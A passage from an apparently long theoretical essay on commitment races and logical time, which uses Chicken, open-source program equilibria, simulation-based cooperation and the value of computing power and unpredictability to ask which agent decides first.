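A race to commit requires that one agent can come before the other. When Ben ran a copy of Ann's program, Ann came first because his choice depended on hers but not the reverse. But suppose Ann also has a copy of Ben's program. She runs it to predict his choice, the copy runs her program to predict hers, and so on. Each choice now seems to depend on the other, so it is no longer clear that either driver is first.

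### If both agents want to be first

Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in 2009, ten years before Kokotajlo's post. Being logically second in Chicken is a disadvantage, so both drivers want to be first. Yudkowsky took this as a strong argument that neither will be first, and that the solution doesn't involve a fixed order of decisions. He suggested that the agents might choose at random, as players do when they have to move simultaneously, but he hadn't worked this out.

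The argument also applies to games in which it is better to be second. In rock-paper-scissors, each player would like to know the other's move and play whatever beats it. People in the same discussion considered a contest between programs that can read each other's code and have the same amount of computing time. One solution is for each program to start from a number its author picked at random, scramble it repeatedly until time has almost run out, and take its move from the result. An opponent would need nearly all of its own time to work out that move, and it also has its own number to scramble, so neither program gets to choose its move after learning the other's.

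Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for agents in identical positions, since nothing could make one of them first. But it doesn't show that they will avoid a crash. If Ann and Ben both commit without modelling each other, neither takes the other's choice as given, so neither is logically first, but they still crash. The argument is also weaker for agents that differ. Yudkowsky himself suggested that a civilisation whose minds had evolved to be somewhat crazy might move first by committing for bad reasons, whatever its opponent had decided.

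### Ordering computations by their proofs

Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) gives some toy models that make the order more definite. In the simplest, a machine proves every theorem of some formal system, starting with those that have the shortest proofs. A fact's position in logical time is the point at which its proof appears. Suppose Ann always goes straight, and proving this takes 50 lines. Ben's program searches for a proof of what Ann does and then best-responds. To prove that Ben swerves, the machine has to go through his search, including the 50 lines about Ann, so the proof might take 500 lines and Ann's choice would come earlier than Ben's.

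The order of reasoning gets more complicated if the agents use different logics. In the formal version of Newcomb's problem, for instance, the agent is later in proof length, but the predictor is later in logical strength because it has stronger axioms. In the agent's logic, the predictor's guess comes early and can't depend on the agent's choice, although an outside observer can see that it does.

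Logical induction more or less merges the two dimensions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) showed that an inductor learns patterns in the results of long computations, often well before it has the resources to run them. For example, if a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, the inductor learns to expect this. Demski points out that an inductor also learns to predict what a stronger logic would conclude, so adding axioms has much the same effect as adding computing time. An inductor that has run for longer is therefore later in logical time.

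But a young inductor can forecast an older one, which makes the reasoning circular again. Suppose Ann has run her inductor for a thousand steps and Ben has run his for a million. Ann can't reproduce Ben's reasoning, but she can study how similar agents behave in versions of the game small enough for her to work through. If such agents reliably end up swerving, she will expect Ben to swerve. Meanwhile, Ben can calculate exactly what she does. Each predicts the other well, although Ben has thought a thousand times longer.

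Demski answers that Ann's forecast always has some chance of being wrong, because she hasn't run the computation she is predicting. Ben's actual choice therefore adds a little information that her forecast lacked, and this breaks the circle. He thinks the same is true of the purely logical case, where the risk is that the predictor's extra axioms contradict each other.

This information may be too slight to matter in practice. If Ann is 97% sure that Ben will swerve, going straight is worth 2.61 to her and swerving is worth 1.97, so she goes straight, as she would if she were certain. Ben is still later than Ann in principle, but their choices depend on each other, since she forecasts his and he calculates hers. The order matters more if Ann has barely begun to think, because an inductor's early beliefs may be too poor for forecasts like these.

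Two agents can also both choose after a shared signal, so that neither is ahead of the other. Demski reports that agents who choose by logical induction more or less converge to correlated equilibria, in which players respond to a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and none of them gains by ignoring it. In Chicken, Ann and Ben could let a coin decide who goes straight. Ben does best to follow the coin, because he knows that Ann is going straight whenever it has him swerve, and that she is swerving whenever it has him go straight. They never crash, and each gets 2 on average. For agents that only think about each other, the signal would have to be some pattern they have both learned. Nothing guarantees that it will be fair, since a signal that always sends Ann straight is also a correlated equilibrium.

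### Loops of information

Demski finds the same circularity in ordinary game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player best-responds as if the other had chosen first. He leaves open whether prediction really allows logical time to loop, or whether it can't loop and the traditional models are flawed.

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* gives a reason to think that a Nash equilibrium isn't a loop. The essay classifies decisions by how information flows between them. Ann may be able to respond to Ben's choice, Ben may be able to respond to hers, neither may be able to respond, or each may try to respond to the other. Only the last is a loop. In an ordinary simultaneous game, neither player can respond. If Ann goes straight and Ben swerves, they are in equilibrium because neither would want to change after learning the other's choice, but neither had to learn it before choosing.

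When programs read each other's code, their decisions can depend on each other in a loop, and some of these loops have a consistent solution. FairBot is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Against a copy of itself, each program seems to need the other's answer first. But in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) found that programs of this kind can cooperate with each other, even if their code differs, and that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

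Löb's theorem explains this, as it did the explosion at Troll Bridge. The theorem is that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be that both FairBots cooperate. If there is a proof of it, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this conditional from the programs' code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each program then finds that proof and cooperates.

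*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to check this resolution of the circle for programs that only consider proofs up to some sufficiently large length. The two programs can have different length limits, as Oesterheld and his interviewer note in *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast episode on programs that read each other's code. One agent can therefore have much more computing power than the other without either being first.

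However, the outcome depends on which proof the programs look for. If each program defects when it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates, then by the same theorem both defect. The essay on strategic time concludes that a program should include its owner's ranking of the outcomes, so that it looks for the better loops first. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Ben can both rank mutual cooperation above mutual defection. But in Chicken, each most prefers the outcome in which the other swerves.

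Other loops have no consistent solution. Suppose both drivers use a program that goes straight if it can prove that the other will swerve, and otherwise swerves. This program is a cautious best-responder with the same structure as ContrarianBot, an example in the essay. If one copy could prove that the other swerves, both copies would find the proof and go straight, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound proof system therefore contains no such proof, and both searches fail and both drivers swerve. They fail to best-respond because neither can find out what the other will do, so each gets 2, although either would have got 3 by going straight.

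### Programs that simulate each other and halt

Simulation seems to be in more trouble than proof. If Ann's program runs Ben's and copies what it does, and Ben's program does the same with hers, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a very small change. Here is his program for the prisoner's dilemma, with the one adjustable number set to 0.05:

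1. With probability 0.05, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent's program playing against this one, and copy its action.

Suppose both players submit this program. Ann's copy has a 95% chance of simulating Ben's, which then has a 95% chance of simulating Ann's, and so on. The average number of simulations is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The chance of reaching a hundred is about 0.6%, and the chance of going on forever is zero. The innermost program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on up to Ann's real move, so Ann's program always cooperates, however many simulations are run.

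In the interview, Oesterheld uses a version of the game where each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. Two copies of the program earn $3 each. If Ben submits a program that always takes the dollar, Ann's program gives him $3 only in the 5% of cases where it doesn't look, so he averages $1.15. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes two copies as a Nash equilibrium. The program also cooperates with opponents that look for proofs, so the players don't have to agree on a method beforehand.

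Neither of the real players is first. We might regard the innermost program as the first mover, because it is the only one that acts without simulating the other player, but it isn't always the same player's program. In the series that Ann's program starts, it is a copy of her own program 51% of the time and a copy of Ben's the rest of the time. Ben's program starts a separate series with its own random numbers.

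The simulations still have an order, which becomes important when there are more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, treat the nested simulations as rounds of a repeated game that the programs play internally. Suppose Ann simulates Ben and sees him defect. She may want to punish him, but perhaps he defected only because his own simulation showed a third player, Cleo, defecting. Ann needs to know who defected first. She can't simply simulate both of them, because each simulation would then produce almost two more on average, and the process might never end. In Cooper and colleagues' solution, a program draws its own round number at random, then controls the random numbers of the programs it simulates so that they are in earlier rounds. They also prove that a broad class of simulating programs can be thought of this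 way, with each program in some random round and able to detect only deviations from earlier rounds.

Oesterheld's program stops simulating at random, but if simulations stop because a program runs out of computing time, one player can be first. Suppose Ann's program can run for 1,000 steps and Ben's for 100,000. Each program tries to simulate the other in full and play a best response, but takes a default action if it runs out of time.

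1. Ann's program starts to simulate Ben's, which starts to simulate hers. After 1,000 steps she has no answer, and she takes her default action.
2. Ben's program simulates all of this, including Ann's failed attempt to simulate him, and has time to spare.
3. Ben now knows her default action and responds to it.

Ann is logically earlier, even though both programs followed the same instructions. If her default is to go straight, Ben swerves, but in other games her smaller budget may put her at a disadvantage. Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 paper on simulation has a similar order because it allows only one player to simulate the other.

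The two ways of stopping differ in whether a program can tell its place in the chain of simulations. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device that shows two agents a simulation of their own prisoner's dilemma before they play it. If the simulated agents have no such device, any agent that has watched a simulation knows that it is real. It then has no observer to influence by cooperating, so both real agents defect. If the simulated agents also have the device, and it has a 1% chance of failing to run at every level, no agent can tell whether it is real or whether another agent is watching, and cooperation becomes possible.

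Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. The innermost simulation starts last by the clock but corresponds to the first round, and the real game corresponds to the last round. Limiting the number of simulations makes the game equivalent to a finitely repeated one. If players know the exact number of rounds in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round.

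### Every game as a repeated game

Demski reached a similar picture without any special device. An agent that wants to know how a game will go looks at similar games small enough for it to work through, including the same game between the same players when they have had less time to think. All of these games are in the agent's logical past, so it can treat the real one as the latest round of a long series. Even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, it can still play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's previous move.

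This helps explain how agents could cooperate without either being first, but it also allows many worse outcomes. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players of an infinitely repeated game can sustain almost any average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them to. In Chicken, a driver can always get at least 1 by swerving. Ann and Ben could take turns going straight and average 2 each. Ann could also go straight in nine rounds out of ten, which gives her an average of 2.8 and Ben 1.2. They could even both swerve in most rounds but crash in one out of twenty, and average 1.4 each. Neither would skip the crash if the other would respond by going straight in every later round.

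Kovarik and colleagues find the same range of outcomes, and warn that one agent could use the threat of defection to extort the other. They expect this to be less of a problem in practice, since agents would probably agree to use the device only if everyone expected to gain. That protection may not extend to agents that predict each other in their own thoughts, because they may never get the chance to refuse.

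Repetition also gives agents a reason to influence what others learn. Ann could go straight in all the small, early versions of the game so that Ben looks back at them and learns to swerve. But Ben could try to teach her the same lesson. Demski cites an observation by Yoav Shoham and his co-authors that it is hard to separate teaching from learning when several agents are doing both. Adding more rounds doesn't help, because a longer series is still one repeated game. Ann no longer has to commit before Ben does, but she still gains if he is the one who adapts.

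These lessons work only if both drivers are looking at the same series of games. A comment under Demski's post uses Parfit's Hitchhiker to illustrate the problem. Ekman has just seen from the hitchhiker's face that he wouldn't pay. Repeating the promise won't help, because he is the same person who was lying a moment ago. The comment describes an imaginary history in which an early version of the hitchhiker got a ride and didn't pay, Ekman learned from this, and a later version died in the desert. The real hitchhiker has to show that he comes after all these events and has learned from them, and also that thinking further during the drive won't change his mind.

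If he and Ekman had the same history in mind, he might prove this by mentioning a small detail of it. But they may be unable or unwilling to settle on one history. In Chicken, Ann might have studied a set of small games in which drivers like Ben learned to swerve, while Ben studied another set in which drivers like Ann learned to swerve. In the real game, both would go straight because each would expect the other to swerve.

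Cooper and colleagues show how much a shared history can matter. Three pirates can cooperate and split their gold equally, with 10 pieces each. A pirate who defects gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everybody gets 9. If the pirates' programs share a source of random numbers, they can all be in the same round, see the same history and punish a defector together, so they can sustain the equal split. If each program has only its own random numbers, the other two may not both notice a defection, and one lawyer is not enough to punish it. Under mild conditions, programs that rely on simulation alone then can't sustain the equal split. The result doesn't carry over directly to Chicken, because two drivers don't have to coordinate a punishment, but agents that reason separately have no obvious substitute for the shared random numbers.

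### When there is an order to race in

An agent can be logically first if its opponent can work out what it will do and its own choice doesn't depend on the opponent's. Ann meets this condition if she runs out of computing time before Ben does. She can also meet it on purpose by using a program that ignores him.

A loop between two programs therefore doesn't end the race, because somebody still has to choose the programs. Two cautious best-responders both swerve. If Ann replaces hers with a program that always goes straight, Ben's program can't prove that she will swerve, so it swerves, and she gets 3 instead of 2. Other programs on Ben's side would make this switch less attractive. The table shows what happens in Chicken if Ben uses each of four programs. In every case, two copies of the same program swerve and get 2 each. The simulating programs swerve outright with probability 0.05.

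| Ben's program | Ann gets by always going straight | Ben then gets |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight only if it can prove that Ann swerves | 3 | 1 |
| Swerves only if it can prove that Ann swerves | −10 | −10 |
| Simulates Ann and copies her | −9.35 | −9.45 |
| Simulates Ann and, if she goes straight, does so too just over 8% of the time | just under 2 | about 0.15 |

Any of the last three programs lets Ben swerve when he meets a copy of himself while giving Ann no reason to commit. The fourth program implements Yudkowsky's refusal rule by simulating its opponent, and Ben loses as much as before if Ann has committed regardless. So mutual modelling can remove the reward for being first, but only if Ann takes Ben's program into account when she chooses hers.

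If Ann can predict which program Ben will choose and he can't predict hers, his choice is logically earlier. He could then choose a program that always goes straight, and she would do best to swerve. If each can predict the other's choice, the circle reappears in the choice of programs, and the agents need some way to settle it there too. If neither can, they choose simultaneously, and each may choose a program that always goes straight in the hope that the other has chosen one that responds. This last case is most likely for agents that have only just begun to reason, since neither has had time to learn what the other tends to do.

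## Whether more computation helps or hurts

When Ann's program could run for 1,000 steps and Ben's for 100,000, Ann came first in logical time because she ran out of steps. If her default was to go straight, she won because of her smaller budget. If this holds generally, agents in a commitment race have a reason to be weaker reasoners, or at least to look weaker. Dai and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2009, in the same discussion where Yudkowsky doubted that either driver would be logically first.

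### Stupid winners

One of Dai's examples is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that reason in much the same way. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each agent can therefore expect the other to decide as it does, so both cooperate.

Suppose the agent that moves second has enough computing power to simulate the first one exactly. Once it has calculated the first agent's move, its own choice gives it no further evidence about that move. Defecting gets it 1 more whatever the first agent did, so it defects. The first agent foresees this and defects too. Both get 1, although two weaker agents would have got 5 each. This is Drescher's puzzle again, with a second player in place of the predictor.

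Nesov asked why the stronger agent would provoke mutual defection when it could prove general facts about the other program without running it. Dai replied that the agent doesn't choose whether to run it. Dai's version of updateless decision theory treats the subroutine that estimates the effects of each option as a black box. If that subroutine is as accurate as possible, it will simulate the other agent whenever it can, even when this leads to mutual defection.

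Dai found a similar result in a game without a difference in computing power. Omega runs a contest between three AIs, two that it built to follow Yudkowsky's decision theory and one that a contestant designs. Omega's AIs can read the contestant's program. Two of the three then play the prisoner's dilemma once, without knowing which AI they are facing. If the contestant submits a simple best-responder, it always defects. Each of Omega's AIs has an even chance of facing the other, which will make the same choice, so cooperating earns 2.5 on average and defecting earns 1. Omega's AIs therefore cooperate, and the defector gets 6 against either of them. An AI like Omega's would have got only 5.

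Dai called this "stupid winners" and asked whether it could be a reasonable outcome. Yudkowsky compared the simple AI to a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. The cardboard is logically first, but it can't adapt to anything more complicated, and somebody had to write on it. A contestant who submits it is counting on how Omega's AIs will respond. Those AIs could therefore respond to the contestant's plan by defecting whenever somebody submits the cardboard.

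That reply doesn't cover a defector that nobody designed, because a threat would have no one to deter. Another participant imagined a child born with a mutation that makes him defect, in a large population of cooperators who can't tell him from anyone else. He gets 6 from each neighbour, while they get 5 from each other.

If a share *m* of the population has the mutation, a cooperator gets 5(1 − *m*) on average and a mutant gets 6(1 − *m*) + *m*, which is always 1 more. The mutation could therefore spread to four fifths of the population before 5(1 − *m*) fell below 1 and the cooperators would gain by all switching to defection. Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that the cooperators could set a lower threshold, so that any noticeable group of defectors would end cooperation for everyone. This would deter people who defect on purpose, but it wouldn't deter mutants, so cooperation would only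 collapse sooner.

### Throwing power away

Yudkowsky argued more generally that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always use less. It also shouldn't regret having more knowledge, because it can always follow the strategy it would have followed without that knowledge. Economists make a similar assumption, called free disposal, that an extra resource can't hurt its owner if the owner can freely discard it. Yudkowsky regarded an agent's regret about its own power as a sure sign of a fault in its decision theory.

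Dai had two objections. If Ben's opponents reason as he does, they may also decide to use less computing power when he does, so he gains no advantage. And an opponent too weak to simulate Ben may not believe that he is holding back. Only an agent that really lacks the computing power, and whose opponent knows this, seems to have the advantage of being first.

The second objection is more damaging to free disposal, as an example from Chicken shows. Ann does best to commit if she thinks the chance that Ben will discover her commitment and yield to it is above 11/12, or about 92%. Suppose Ben has an old computer, and Ann puts the chance at 90%. She waits, both drivers swerve, and Ben gets a payoff of 2. Then he buys a better computer, and she raises her estimate to 99%. Now she commits, and Ben gets 1. Leaving the new computer switched off wouldn't help him, because Ann responded to what he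 could compute and committed before he decided not to use it. He would only be more likely to miss her commitment and crash.

Ben can regain what he lost by destroying the computer where Ann can see it, but this is itself a kind of commitment, and he has to make it before she commits. Ann may destroy hers for the same reason. If each sees what the other has done, they are back in ordinary Chicken, where each gets about 1.92 on average in the equilibrium in which both choose at random. If neither sees it, each may go straight, believing that the other can still look and will give way.

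Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd for agents to compete to be stupider, and called computing power a red herring. In simple problems his decision theory needs hardly any computation, so only a very weak agent would be unable to apply it. He saw who moves first as a contest over how the agents' decisions depend on each other, which has little to do with who runs out of computing time. He added that an agent should not respond to most threats of this kind, because responding encourages others to make them.

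Yudkowsky is right that Ben's computer harms Ben only because Ann expects him to yield. If she knew that he followed the refusal rule, a better computer would make him more certain to notice her commitment and refuse to reward it. So his computing power is harmless if he has the right policy and she knows it. But Yudkowsky's first argument, that Ben could always use less computation, was meant to hold whatever others believed, and it does not.

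Kovařík and colleagues give a formal example in which free disposal fails even though the extra power is optional and carries no direct penalty. Their example is the game between Row and Col, in which the ability to simulate Col left Row worse off. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Col plays left | Col plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

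Without simulation, Col plays left and Row plays down. When Row can simulate Col for free, there is a second equilibrium, in which Col plays right and Row plays up.

In that equilibrium, Row can't get back to a payoff of 2 just by declining to simulate. Col still plays right, so Row gets 1 by playing up and 0 by playing down. To get 2, she would need Col to know that she had given up the ability to simulate. The original equilibrium still exists, so free simulation doesn't always harm Row. But Kovařík and colleagues show that the original equilibrium no longer survives if the players might make tiny mistakes, and that it disappears altogether if somebody pays Row to simulate.

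### What being modelled does to a player

Yudkowsky suggested in 2009 that moving second in logical time is always a disadvantage, and asked for counterexamples. People offered several, including warfare, haggling over a price when neither side knows the market, and rock-paper-scissors, where a player loses every time if the other can compute its move. One participant imagined choosing the move with a calculation on an enormous number of digits of pi that only the stronger side could carry out. Programs with equal computing time could hide their moves from each other, but a much stronger program wins.

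Being modelled therefore helps a player in Chicken and hurts it in rock-paper-scissors. A theorem about commitment explains much of the difference. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), von Stengel and Zamir compare a simultaneous two-player game with a version in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, best-responds. The leader may commit to a mixed strategy, in which case the follower learns the probability of each move but not which move will come up. Von Stengel and Zamir prove that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, including correlated equilibria, in which the players respond to a shared signal.

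In rock-paper-scissors, the leader can commit to playing each move a third of the time. The follower learns nothing useful, and both average zero, as they would without the commitment. In Chicken, suppose Ann commits to going straight with probability *s*. Ben swerves if *s* is above 1/12, and Ann then gets 2 + *s* on average, so she does best by committing to go straight for certain.

So in a two-player game, being modelled by a best-responder need not hurt a player who can randomise in private, but it does hurt if the other side can also predict the outcome of the random choice. An earlier report by the same authors, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), adds that in games without special coincidences among the payoffs, the leader's payoff is a single number. In Chicken, leadership therefore also determines which equilibrium the players reach. The 2010 paper says that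 most of its conclusions fail with three or more players, so they may not carry over to a commitment race among many agents.

The political scientist Steven Brams studied the follower's side of the problem in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), in which a person plays against a superior being who can foresee the person's choice. Brams considers all 78 distinct games in which two players each have two moves and rank the four outcomes from best to worst without ties. In six of them, including Chicken, this foresight guarantees the person's favourite outcome and gives the superior being a worse one. In two others, it prevents the players from reaching an outcome that both would prefer.

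The paradox arises only if the superior being is omniscient and the person knows it. An omniscient driver would lose nothing in Chicken if everyone thought he was an ordinary one. A comment under *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game of Chicken against God, who loses because he sees that the other driver won't swerve. The commenter concludes that God would refuse to play or would change the payoffs, but notes that anyone who is merely very good at prediction would have the same problem.

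Brams avoids the paradox by changing the rules. In his theory of moves, players can take turns changing their first choices. A person who goes straight can no longer count on the game ending there, because the superior being can respond with its own moves. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that this leaves the paradox intact in normal games, where each player makes one choice and cannot change it. A game that can end in a real collision is of this kind. Bargaining often isn't, since the parties may be able to withdraw a demand after discovering a clash, as they can under the boomerang protocol.

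Having less computational power can also be an advantage in a long series of games. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, study a repeated game between a player with unlimited reasoning ability and one that has to use a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states that determine its next move and change in response to the opponent's moves. The machine must be connected, meaning that it can always get from any state to any other, so it can't become permanently stuck punishing the opponent.

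The unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whichever machine it faces. Roughly, it can experiment until it understands the machine and then exploit it. Because no punishment is permanent, the experiments don't lower its average payoff in the long run. But the weaker player knows this, and in some games can use it for what Gilboa and Samet call blackmail. In repeated Chicken, for instance, Ann could choose a single-state machine that always goes straight. Ben would work this out after a few crashes and swerve from then on, so in the long run Ann would average 3 and Ben 1.

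Their subtitle, *The Tyranny of the Weak*, describes only some games. They prove that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the unlimited player can hold the machine to the payoff it could guarantee itself against any opponent. The machine's advantage in Chicken also depends on the other player being able to adapt. If Ben also had to use a machine and chose the same one, the two players would crash in every round.

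### Contests of prediction

When neither player wants the other to foresee its move, computing power has a more straightforward effect. Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, describes a contest in which an evader and a predictor each produce a 0 or a 1 in every round. The predictor wins if the two digits match, and the evader wins if they differ. For any limit on the evader's computing time, Hibbard proves that some predictor eventually foresees every move of every evader within that limit. The predictor works as follows:

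1. In round *n*, it runs every possible evader program up to a certain length, which grows with *n*.
2. It discards those that disagree with the moves it has seen so far.
3. It predicts the next move of the first program left on the list.

Programs drop out when they make mistakes, and after some finite number of rounds only correct predictions remain. The result also holds for an evader, which can run the same procedure and do the opposite of what the predictor would do. Hibbard therefore describes the game as an arms race in computing resources.

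The proof requires the stronger side to have an enormous computational advantage, because it has to simulate all its possible opponents. To test whether smaller advantages matter, Hibbard ran software experiments with players that looked up their opponent's habits in tables. A player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player ended up with all the resources and kept them.

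Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, gives a reason to doubt that a moderate advantage must have this effect. He studies repeated zero-sum games between two automata as both grow without limit. Even if the number of states in one automaton is the square or cube of the number in the other, the value of the game approaches the value of a single round between unrestricted players. In rock-paper-scissors that value is zero, so in the limit the player with the larger automaton gains nothing, provided that the other player can choose its automaton at random. To gain a lasting advantage, a player would need an automaton whose size grows faster than any fixed power of the other's size.

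Hibbard's players are also less clever than the ones in Ben-Porath's theorem, and they gain resources by winning, so a small early lead can grow. Hibbard could stop either player from taking everything by making random moves more frequent. A player that chooses truly at random wins half the rounds whatever its opponent does, but one that calculates digits that only look random will lose to an opponent with enough computing power.

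### Paying for a prediction

Commitment races combine both kinds of game, since agents want others to foresee their demands but not their willingness to give way. Whether more predictive power helps therefore depends on the payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game, so no known method can decide this quickly in all cases. They also identify some types of game in which the effect of simulation is clear.

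In zero-sum games, simulation never hurts the simulator or helps the simulated player, whatever it costs. In games where the only obstacle to a deal is that one player can't be trusted, there is an equilibrium in which both gain if simulating that player is cheap enough. In the trust game with the company's AI, making simulation cheaper leads the company to cheat less but doesn't lead Alice to simulate more often. If the cost falls from $7,000 to $1,000, the company cheats 1% of the time instead of 7%, and Alice's average gain rises by $7,500. If simulation costs more than $20,000, she doesn't simulate and there is no deal. At any positive cost, there is also an equilibrium in which she expects theft and declines.

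Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose one person invites another to join a start-up that will earn them 100 each. The partner puts the profits in an account protected by a password of four letters. There are 456,976 such passwords, and a wrong guess means prison, so nobody would try. But if the first person can simulate the partner's choice of password with little computation, he'll steal the money. The partner foresees this and turns down the invitation. Both would be better off if simulation took too much computation to be worth using. A promise not to simulate wouldn't help, because the first person would want to break it once the money was in the account.

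In Chicken, if somebody pays Ben to simulate Ann, only the equilibrium that favours her remains. Whether this hurts him depends on what would have happened otherwise. His payoff would have been 3 in the equilibrium that favours him, about 1.92 if both had chosen at random, and 1 if they had reached Ann's preferred equilibrium anyway.

If Ben has to pay even a small fee to check what Ann will do, the equilibrium he prefers is restored. When both drivers expect Ann to swerve, he can go straight without checking, so she would only cause a crash by going straight too. More generally, Kovařík and colleagues show that an equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice survives whenever simulation isn't subsidised. Ann therefore has to be confident that Ben will check, not just that he can, and an agent for whom prediction is slow or expensive is harder to exploit in this way. In some games,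 both players can profit only if simulation is neither free nor prohibitively expensive.

### Unpredictability as a defence

All these results on paid simulation assume that the simulator learns the exact move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* studies the case where the simulator learns only the probability of each move. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to analyse it. If the robot plays rock-paper-scissors using a private source of randomness, she learns only that it plays each move a third of the time, which doesn't help her.

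The same privacy removes the benefit of simulation in a simple trust game. Alice can lend Bob $100,000. If his robot cooperates, each gains $20,000. If it defects, Bob takes everything she lent. Analysing the robot costs her $2,000. Bob does better with a robot that cooperates 99% of the time than with one that always cooperates, since Alice will still lend to it. By the same reasoning, he can lower the rate to just over 83%, the point at which lending is barely worthwhile for her. She then gains almost nothing from the loan, which doesn't cover the $2,000 she spent on the analysis. She therefore doesn't pay for the analysis, Bob has no reason to send an honest robot, and they make no deal.

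The deal can still work if Alice has a third option. Suppose she can lend on safer terms that give each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and limit her loss to $25,000 if it doesn't. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she switches to the safer terms, which Bob likes less. He therefore keeps the rate at 88%, where she still makes a profit of nearly $6,000 before the cost of the analysis. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob occasionally sends a robot that always defects, and Alice sometimes chooses the safer terms without looking. Both benefit if the analysis is cheap enough. But the paper proves that learning the probabilities never helps in a game where the robot sees what Alice has done before it acts.

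Privacy helps in the start-up example, because the other person can learn that the partner chooses passwords at random without learning the password. In the game between Row and Col, privacy leaves Row, the predictor, even worse off. Col can commit to playing left a third of the time and right otherwise. Row then does no better by playing down than by playing up, and if she plays up, Col averages about 2.33 and she averages about 0.67.

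An agent without a source of true randomness can still make itself computationally hard to predict. Ann could decide at the last moment by scrambling obscure details of her memories and acting on one digit of the result. She does the calculation only once, but an opponent needs her memories and enough time to repeat it. She could also use a procedure that branches at random into many calculations. Following one branch takes little computation, but estimating how often the branches lead her to swerve may take a great deal. A sensible opponent won't put more computation into a prediction than it is worth.

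In Chicken, this defence helps a driver who might yield more than one who wants to commit. If Ann can't work out how Ben would respond to a commitment, she has to rely on her general view of drivers, which will rarely make her 92% sure that he would yield. Ben is then safer even if he would have swerved.

Ann would normally rather be predictable, but Ben will swerve as long as he thinks the chance of her going straight is more than one in twelve. If he knows she is tossing a coin, he swerves, and she averages 2.5. If both toss coins, each averages −1. Unpredictable agents can therefore still threaten each other and crash, although they crash less often than agents that have both committed.

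### Power, thinking and transparency

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish how much computing power an agent owns, how much it thinks before it commits, and how easily others can model it. Dai's weak agents have little computing power, so they also think little and are easy to simulate. But these three quantities can vary separately. Ann might own a huge computer, think about bargaining for a year without modelling Ben, and then bind herself to a one-line program that always goes straight. She then has all the advantages of the weak driver in Dai's argument, except that she has to convince Ben that the program is binding. Ben might own a very slow computer and still be hard to predict because he acts on private memories.

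More computing power harms an agent when others expect it to use that power to adapt to them. The agent can remove that expectation by being known to refuse to adapt, or by giving up the power visibly and in time, but not by quietly leaving it unused. Thinking longer harms an agent only if it reveals something that will make the agent give way, or if others commit in the meantime. An agent can choose how long to think, so free disposal applies to thinking time, and this makes the race possible because each agent can forgo thinking that would have benefited both. Being easy to model helps an agent that wants others to rely on its promises or yield to its threats, but harms one whose opponent gains by surprising it or by learning that it will yield.

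The table compares five games, with the payoff of the player who may be modelled listed first. The predictor always looks, except in the trust game, where payoffs are in thousands of dollars and looking costs 2.

| Game | No prediction | Predictor learns the exact move | Predictor learns only the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1.92, 1.92 if both choose at random | 3, 1 | 3, 1, because the modelled driver prefers to be certain |
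| Rock-paper-scissors | 0, 0 | −1, 1 (if the loser pays 1) | 0, 0 |
| Row and Col, with Col modelled | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2.33, 0.67 |
| Trust game with Bob's robot | 0, 0 | 20, 17.6 | 0, 0 |
| Start-up with a password | 100, 100 | No deal | 100, 100 |

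## Whether the race carries over to bargaining across worlds

In the trust game, Alice and Bob share a world, where she can pay to analyse his robot before she lends him money. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben govern civilisations too far apart to exchange signals. Both want an archive of extinct species to exist, and neither minds where. The archive is worth 12 to each of them, and keeping one lowers the keeper's payoff by 2. If Ann keeps an archive, she gets 10. If she doesn't, she gets 12 if Ben keeps one and nothing if he doesn't, so she does better to leave the job to him if she is more than 5/6 sure he will do it. Ben faces the same choice. The game resembles Chicken, with leaving the job to the other corresponding to going straight.

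### What distance takes away

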